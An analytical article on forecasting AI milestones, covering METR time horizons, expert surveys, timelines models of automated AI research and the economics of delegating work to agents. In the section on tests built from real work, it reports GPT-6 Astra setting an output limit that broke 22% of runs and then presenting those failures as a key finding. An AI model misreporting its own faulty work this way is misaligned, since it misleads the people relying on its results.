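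AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and it doesn't convert directly into time horizons. METR's fitted line for Anthropic rises by about 29 index points a year, and five points once corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double about every two months, much faster than the 3.6 months in METR's November update. The two indices may have different units, and the update covers more companies, but a forecaster still shouldn't simply halve the doubling time.

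### Forecasts from an index or from task difficulty

METR publishes measurements slowly and skips many models, so some forecasters extend a capability index instead and convert the result to a time horizon in hours. This conversion adds its own error. Of two models released on February 5, 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the Epoch index and had a 12-hour horizon, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher, at 156.2, but had a 5.8-hour horizon.

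If the time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in score, a forecaster who starts from Opus 4.6 will expect a 40-hour horizon at a score of 163.7, while one who starts from GPT-5.3-Codex will expect it at 170.1. If the best score rises by 14 points a year from 156.2, it will reach 163.7 in August 2026 and 170.1 in February 2027. Fitting the trend to many models averages out some of this difference, but the forecast for a particular company can still be off by months.

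Another approach is to estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulty and model ability together, then used METR's 170 original tasks to convert difficulty into the time a human would need. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and the conversion accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithms of the times. The paper then estimated human times for tasks in other benchmarks, including bug fixing and cybersecurity, without timing anyone on them.

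Liu and colleagues took the best model in each two-month period and found that horizons doubled about every six months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that rate gives 40 hours in December 2026 and 167 hours in December 2027. The result is only partly independent support for METR's trend, because its scale is based on METR's human completion times, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent.

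The method also can't measure how hard a task is if every model fails it, and those tasks matter most for a forecast. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their cybersecurity test for this reason. Forecasting a 167-hour crossing requires assuming that the relation between difficulty and human time continues beyond anything models can do today. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a reason to doubt that it always will.

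Even an accurate conversion predicts only performance on tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with results OpenAI and Google reported for AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, these gaps equal about a year and a half of progress. The real delay could be longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Forecasts of a threshold in a company's everyday work would do better to extend a trend in that work, once there are enough measurements to fit one.

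### One trend for all developers or one for each

Forecasters can predict when a company will cross a threshold by fitting a line to that company's models alone or to the pooled models of several companies. Pooling gives many more data points but requires assuming that the companies improve at similar rates.

By early 2026, OpenAI's horizon had grown from 214 minutes with GPT-5 to 5.9 hours with GPT-5.2, doubling every 174 days. Extending that trend would have put OpenAI at 40 hours in April 2027. Using the pooled doubling time of 131 days from the same starting point would have given a forecast of December 2026. OpenAI reportedly reached about 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra by November 20, 2026, so the pooled forecast was much closer.

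Extending Anthropic's own rate would have produced an error in the other direction. Anthropic's horizon had doubled about every 65 days between August 2025 and February 2026, which implied 167 hours by early October 2026, about four times the working week reported from METR's November update. In both cases, half a year of data was too little to distinguish a lasting difference in pace from chance variation among a few releases.

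But pooling companies' data can also show an acceleration when no single company's growth sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. The trend in record-setting models can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead from a slower one. The frontier's new slope may last, but it would be wrong to apply it to the company that fell behind.

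A compromise is to start from the company's own rate and move it partway toward the pooled one:

b = w × b(own) + (1 − w) × b(pooled), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much companies' true rates typically differ, and s is the uncertainty in this company's rate. Suppose a company's index score has risen by 20 points a year, give or take 6, while the pooled rate is 14 and true rates typically differ by 3. Then w is 9/45, or 0.2, and the best estimate is 15.2 points a year. As the company releases more models, s shrinks and its own record counts for more.

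When a company has only three or four comparable models, the pooled slope is usually the best choice, combined with the company's own current level so that the forecast keeps the company's lag. A separate slope makes sense when the company has a long record or a known reason to progress at a different pace, such as a much larger supply of chips. Separate fits are also safer when one company is unusually strong in the field the threshold covers.

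It is hard to say whether forecasts for Anthropic's models should now use a separate slope. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high and the pooled figure is safer to use. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case the rivals' scores are inflated and Anthropic's own trend is the better one to extend.

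## Forecasts from judgment and from models of AI development

Extending a trend line assumes progress will continue much as before, so forecasters who expect a change need another method. They can ask people for probabilities, since people can weigh the trend against everything else they know. Or they can model what drives progress, mainly computing power, researchers and AI's own contribution to research.

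### Judgments about the 2026 time horizon

In late 2025, when METR's longest published horizon was under three hours, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues about the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents).

On January 14, 2026, Cotra made a similar forecast, with a median of 24 hours. The long-run trend gave just under 20 hours, but Cotra
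 went higher because progress might have sped up recently. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money prediction market, gave much the same forecast at the start of February.

| Forecast | Median | Past 16 hours | Past 32 hours | Past 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | a little over 20 hours | 68% | 29% | – |
| Cotra, January 14 | 24 hours | just under 80% | – | 20% |
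| Manifold, start of February | 20–21 hours | 71% | 23% | 14% |

*The staff median is an interpolation. Cotra's percentages follow from a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.*

If the working week reported from METR's November update means 40 hours, all three medians were roughly half the actual value. They were low by about one doubling, or three to four months of progress at the latest rate.

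The comparison is loose because the forecasters had something like the old task suite in mind. METR's staff anticipated this problem. Their probabilities applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable measure, and they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

Cotra revised the forecast in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a 12-hour horizon. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and the new guess was over 100 hours. The revision overshot the November figure of 40 hours and was further from it than the original forecast, since 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above 40 and 24 hours is 0.7 doublings below. But Cotra's guess was for tasks like METR's old ones, assuming METR could still make them long enough, and the open-ended tasks in the new suite may have lowered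 the result.

The choice of tasks can greatly change such a forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so that prediction and Cotra's could both be right.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. METR's staff gave 68% to passing 16 hours, which happened, so their score is

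(0.68 − 1)² = 0.10

If the horizon had stayed below 16 hours, they would have scored 0.46. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects to score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

The staff's 29% forecast on the 32-hour question scores 0.50 if the new suite counts. Their average over the two questions is then 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both. The Manifold traders averaged 0.34, even though Claude Opus 4.5 had already raised the record to over five hours when they gave these odds.

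These scores are weak evidence about anyone's skill. The same faster-than-expected progress decided both questions, and events with a 29% chance should happen about three times in ten. Checking whether a forecaster's 29% forecasts come true that often requires dozens of forecasts with known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

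Traders have done better so far at forecasting the rate of progress. In March, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the probability of a doubling time of four months or less at 53%. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is in that range, though the market's outcome depends on the models METR has measured by December 31.

### Surveys and expert panels

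Larger surveys cover more than one measure. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
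| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

*OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24% while the survey was open.*

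The forecasters expected large gains and were mostly right. Their biggest benchmark error was on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI guesses from the few dozen written explanations that many forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, partly because they knew developers were training hard for it. That was a reasonable argument, and Epoch AI is puzzled that scores didn't come closer to 90%.

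The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels went up, so these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Forecasting a company's decision is harder than extending a benchmark trend, because the forecaster has to predict how cautious the company will be as well as what its models will be able to do.

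People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than others but were about as accurate. Some well-known forecasters with short timelines also overestimated progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, made their least accurate forecast on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they predicted.

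A more recent panel was too cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that would be reached by the end of the year. The record at the time of the forecasts was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median for December and close to the other two.

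The panel's long-range answers fit poorly with its short-range ones. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December is 1.2 doublings, at about seven months each. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which is another 1.2 doublings over at least three years. The experts' medians therefore imply that progress will slow about fourfold after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a smaller slowdown. Even at METR's original seven-month doubling time, growth from Mythos Preview's horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027.

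The two medians may come from different experts, so perhaps no individual held both views. But people may also anchor on a recent number for questions about this year, and on a general sense of how slowly the world changes for questions about a distant year. A forecaster can catch this by calculating the growth rate that a set of answers implies.

A panel's answers also depend on who is on it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier developers. They had invited 182, and those who agreed may have had stronger views than the rest.

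### How a model of AI development works

The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, maintains a model that calculates dates from the inputs to progress. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In outline, the model works as follows:

1. It projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have.
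2. It combines training compute with the efficiency of the company's software into "effective compute", which determines how capable the company's AI is.
3. From that capability, it estimates how much of the coding AI can do, and adds AI agents and human programmers together into one supply of coding labor.
4. More coding labor, and AI that is better at choosing which experiments to run, make software efficiency grow faster. This raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

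The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates. In August 2026 it added a requirement that a company train a new AI model before benefiting from better software, which makes very fast feedback less likely.

The capability at which AI becomes an Automated Coder is the hardest quantity to set. The original model used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the required horizon at 80% success from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

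The forecast also depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. If every doubling took four months, the 80% horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to a 2,000-hour working year in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median in April was earlier, in mid-2028.

The group now prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

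wait = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians are 2, 20 and five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
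| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

*Calculated from the formula, starting in mid-August 2026.*

Today's uplift moves the forecast date by 20 months, and the evidence on it is poor. METR's experiment with programmers measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers that too low because some developers declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to speed up. Anthropic's employees estimated the uplift at 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them.

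The doubling time is also uncertain. It is based partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 is a median for people chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

The group's third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if three separate teams had produced it, because the same person chose the numbers for all three methods and the group concedes that it may have subconsciously favored its existing views.

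### METR's simpler model

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026), published by METR, presents a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. It forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. This covers much more than coding, so the date is not directly comparable with one for the Automated Coder.

The feedback in models of this kind is easier to follow in a stripped-down form. Suppose AI does a share f of the research work almost instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest. A staff of L researchers then gets through as much work as L/(1 − f) researchers without AI. They also need computing power, C, for experiments. A common way to combine the two is

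R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^(1 − α)

R is the research output, and α measures how much labor matters compared with computing power. If AI's share rises from 50% to 99%, the effective staff becomes 50 times as large. With α at 0.3, research output rises only 3.2-fold, because the extra labor has to wait for experiments. With α at 0.6, it rises tenfold.

That output then improves the software, which makes AI more capable and raises f again. But improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If they get harder quickly, progress speeds up for a while and then settles down. If they stay easy to find, each gain brings the next one sooner. Data from a period when AI did little of the research can't determine how strong this feedback will be, so two forecasters who agree on every current measurement can still make forecasts that differ by years.

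### How the dates have moved since AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the supporting forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

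| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

*Medians, except in the last row. A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an Automated Coder.*

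The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, even though the newest milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is the most demanding. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup. The group concludes that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), which it puts five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's range for the overall speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, so the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4, before allowing for doubt about the 80%. This is a lot to base on one estimate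 for one company. The group published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

The group also grades the scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the later rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the August grading dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks, and the scenario had been too optimistic about SWE-bench in that period. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, close to the seven months the group measured. It also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has seen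 no sign of that.

Since August, the group has made these forecasts on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down and the milestone arrives late, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, so the arrival date alone is not enough to score it.

### Company targets

A company's target differs from other forecasts because the company can put staff and computing power into meeting it and may also judge whether it was met. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman describing these aims as the core of OpenAI's research program.

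On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published data on its researchers' use of agents but didn't specify which measurement determined whether it had reached the goal, or what result was required. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI met the target by its own metrics.

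The announcement is believable. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information for its article *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that GPT-5.6 was preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. But Brown and the people who took the measurements all work for OpenAI. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. This is consistent with working "under human direction" but would not meet a stricter definition of an intern.

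OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. A company has an incentive to be generous in judging whether it has met a goal it has publicized. It can have the opposite incentive with a danger threshold in its safety policy, since crossing the threshold may require costly safeguards. Two companies with equally capable models may therefore announce such milestones on different dates because their incentives differ.

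Altman's prediction can't have a Brier score either, because "plausible" isn't a probability. If OpenAI succeeded, a 50% forecast would score 0.25 and a 90% forecast would score 0.01. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is also imprecise. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make it more precise before putting its chance at around 6%, and called it unfortunate that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions that could be checked sooner.

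OpenAI reports strong progress toward its March 2028 goal of building an AI researcher. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Those abilities are harder to test than the ability to complete an assigned task. OpenAI still has time to specify the tasks, the success rate, how much human help it will allow, and an outside judge. Unless it does, anyone putting a probability on the goal has to predict both what its models will be able to do and what OpenAI will count as an AI researcher.

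## When a measured level becomes useful for long work

An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time could save its user days or waste them, depending largely on how long the user spends checking its work. Neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch index measures this checking time. Forecasting when a model will reach a 40-hour time horizon is therefore not enough to predict when people will hand over a week's work.

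### What delegation saves

Suppose a task takes a person H hours and an agent completes it with probability p. The person also spends R hours explaining the task and checking the result. If the agent succeeds, the person saves H hours, and if it fails, the person has to do the task anyway. The R hours are gone in both cases, so the expected saving is

pH − R

For example, let H be 3 and p be 0.46, which is OpenAI's latest figure for tasks of about that length. Delegating the task then saves 0.88 hours on average if checking takes half an hour, but loses 0.62 hours if checking takes two hours.

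Delegating a task saves time on average whenever the agent's success rate, p, is greater than R/H, the time needed to check the work divided by the time a person would need to do the task. A three-hour task that takes half an hour to check is worth delegating at any success rate above 17%, far below the 50% and 80% for which METR reports horizons. If the check takes two and a half hours, the agent has to succeed more than 83% of the time. No single time horizon can mark the point at which agents become useful, because people with the same agent and equally long tasks may need very different success rates.

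The formula assumes that the person notices every failure. If the person misses a failure with probability m, and each missed failure later costs C hours, the expected saving becomes

pH − R − (1 − p)mC

In the example with a half-hour check, if the check has a 10% chance of missing a failure and a missed failure costs 20 hours, the gain of 0.88 hours becomes a loss of 0.20 hours. Missed errors are a problem even in mathematics. On October 7, 2026, a day after releasing its large collection of AI-written results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

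Other omissions from the formula make delegation look worse than it is. A failed attempt may contain parts worth keeping, and a person can do something else while the agent works. People also delegate jobs they would never have found time for, where the benefit is the result rather than the hours saved. Leaving out the cost of running the agent has the opposite effect.

### OpenAI's delegated tasks

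On November 18, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers had delegated to agents. The rates count only tasks that the agent finished without anyone stepping in. The last two columns below show the longest time a researcher could spend checking the agent's work without being worse off for delegating the task.

| Time a human would need | Success in March | Success in October | Break-even check, March | Break-even check, October |
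|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |

*Success rates as The Rundown AI reports them. Break-even times are pH for tasks of three and six hours.*

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but each success saves more time. In October, a researcher would have saved more time by delegating a six-hour task than a three-hour one, unless the longer task took at least 43 minutes more to check.

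The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If a person needed three hours to do either kind of task and one hour to review an agent's attempt, delegating would save 1.4 hours per training-run check and lose 15 minutes per coding task. Researchers who know which kind of task they have can therefore save much more time than the average suggests.

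The rise in agents' success rate since March is hard to interpret because the mix of tasks also changed. Some of the improvement could come from researchers making better choices about what to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 10% of another. If researchers raise the first kind's share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

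The changing mix of tasks could also have hidden some progress. In September, OpenAI wrote that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work, which would lower success rates if those tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same length. Running October's agents on the tasks from March would separate the effect of the new tasks from the effect of changes in the agents.

OpenAI's scoring method adds more uncertainty. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If it did the same in November and a fifth of the outcomes were unclear, the true rate for two- to four-hour tasks could be from 37% to 57%. Counting only unassisted successes also leaves out many useful results. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent halfway through a six-hour task has still saved most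 of a day, and such interventions were common in the September data.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. Their median use in October was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At those prices, someone whose time is worth $300 an hour would have to save eight hours a day to break even, though running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in return for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means agents make the remaining staff at least 1.67 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and The Rundown AI adds that researchers in interviews criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop."

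### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that this kind of data contradicts the best-known charts of AI progress. The comparison is between 80% horizons converted from Epoch index scores and two other sources, OpenAI's November data and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google come from each company's own models. The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about nine minutes.

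We can roughly check the OpenAI figure by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, treating every task as if it had the middle length of its group (2.8 or 5.7 hours):

| OpenAI's internal work | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It also supports Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon rose by only 30% in seven months. But the 80% horizons are much less certain, because estimating them requires extending the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data.

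The gap is also smaller at 50% success. METR's November update reportedly puts the best models at about 40 hours, 18 times the internal figure of 2 hours 13 minutes.

One of the three objections Naam's post takes up is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. Converting a score to a time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, as the models of February 5 showed, but that error would still leave a gap of more than 16-fold. The gap also appears without conversion. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure for October.

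Another objection is that Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. Such a lead could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 with the best models of September and only 33 with OpenAI's own. It can't explain the 33, because that ratio compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's work.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic has a large lead in everyday work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence for Anthropic's faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's own figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the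 ratings. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, which would settle whether it has a large lead.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious of the three. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as making a wrong idea work. METR checks its tasks for such faults, but a company's everyday work has many of them. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them.

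The effect is large well before that point. The next table repeats the October estimate after removing a share of impossible tasks from each group:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3 hours 31 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |

Nobody has published the true share. OpenAI could estimate it by asking skilled people to attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

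METR's use of newcomers' times may also explain part of the gap. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's contractors six. If that threefold difference were typical and 15% of tasks were impossible, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about fivefold. That is still more than two doublings, or eight to nine months of progress at METR's latest rate.

So Naam is right that one can't tell from METR's chart how useful a model is at work, but a ratio of 33 or 133 probably exaggerates how much worse agents are at real work. Agents with an internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes can still be useful for longer jobs. By the formula, a researcher who can check a three-hour task in half an hour already gains from delegating it.

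### Tests built from real work

Another way to narrow the gap is to test models on work that people do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They scored the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

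Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

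A mistake like that wastes a lot of time because it looks like a result. Failed work can still save time if the faults are easy to see. If a task would take a person three hours, and they spend half an hour checking the agent's failed attempt and an hour and a half repairing it, they still save an hour. Someone who has to rerun the experiment to discover that 22% of it was invalid may save nothing.

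Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six, including the two that lead the Epoch index, met the standard for employees.

The average score makes progress look slower than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. The day an organization hands a task to a model is a good date for when the model crossed the threshold of usefulness, since the organization's own work suffers if it misjudged the model. A yearly count of tasks handed over would be easier to forecast from than an average over the tasks that remain.

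The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of results that people judge at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields. The comment also says that almost half of the failures were below a professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

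On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If a project takes a professional 20 hours, delegating it to an agent with that score saves time on average when explaining the work and checking the result take less than 8 hours 15 minutes. At the earlier score of 2.5%, the limit was half an hour. For many clients, agents probably went from useless to useful on such projects within about a year.

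Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this gain on the Remote Labor Index proof that the model can do previously impossible tasks. Anthropic reported scores of only about 21% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra, so the latest model accounts for half of the year's gain in percentage points. Mowshowitz also notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two other tests in which a judge rates finished work. A forecaster should therefore hesitate to treat the jump on the index as a jump in office work generally.

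### Judgment and speed in research

METR's November update adds tasks that depend on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the pattern in Epoch's tests, and they suggest why an agent that can finish a week of software work may still be a poor colleague. In software, a program can often check whether the agent's work is right, both in training and on the job, but there is no automatic check for whether an evaluation is worth running. If agents propose 50 evaluations and a researcher needs ten minutes to reject each one, rejecting them all takes more than a working day.

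A score of zero is also hard to forecast from. It could stay at zero for years or rise quickly once models come close to the standard. Kinniment and colleagues could make the test more informative by also asking the researchers to rank the failed designs, which would show whether newer models were getting closer.

METR has also tried to measure usefulness directly, as the time that researchers save, but this has become harder as agents have improved. Its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its data as unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure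 time accurately when people ran several agents at once.

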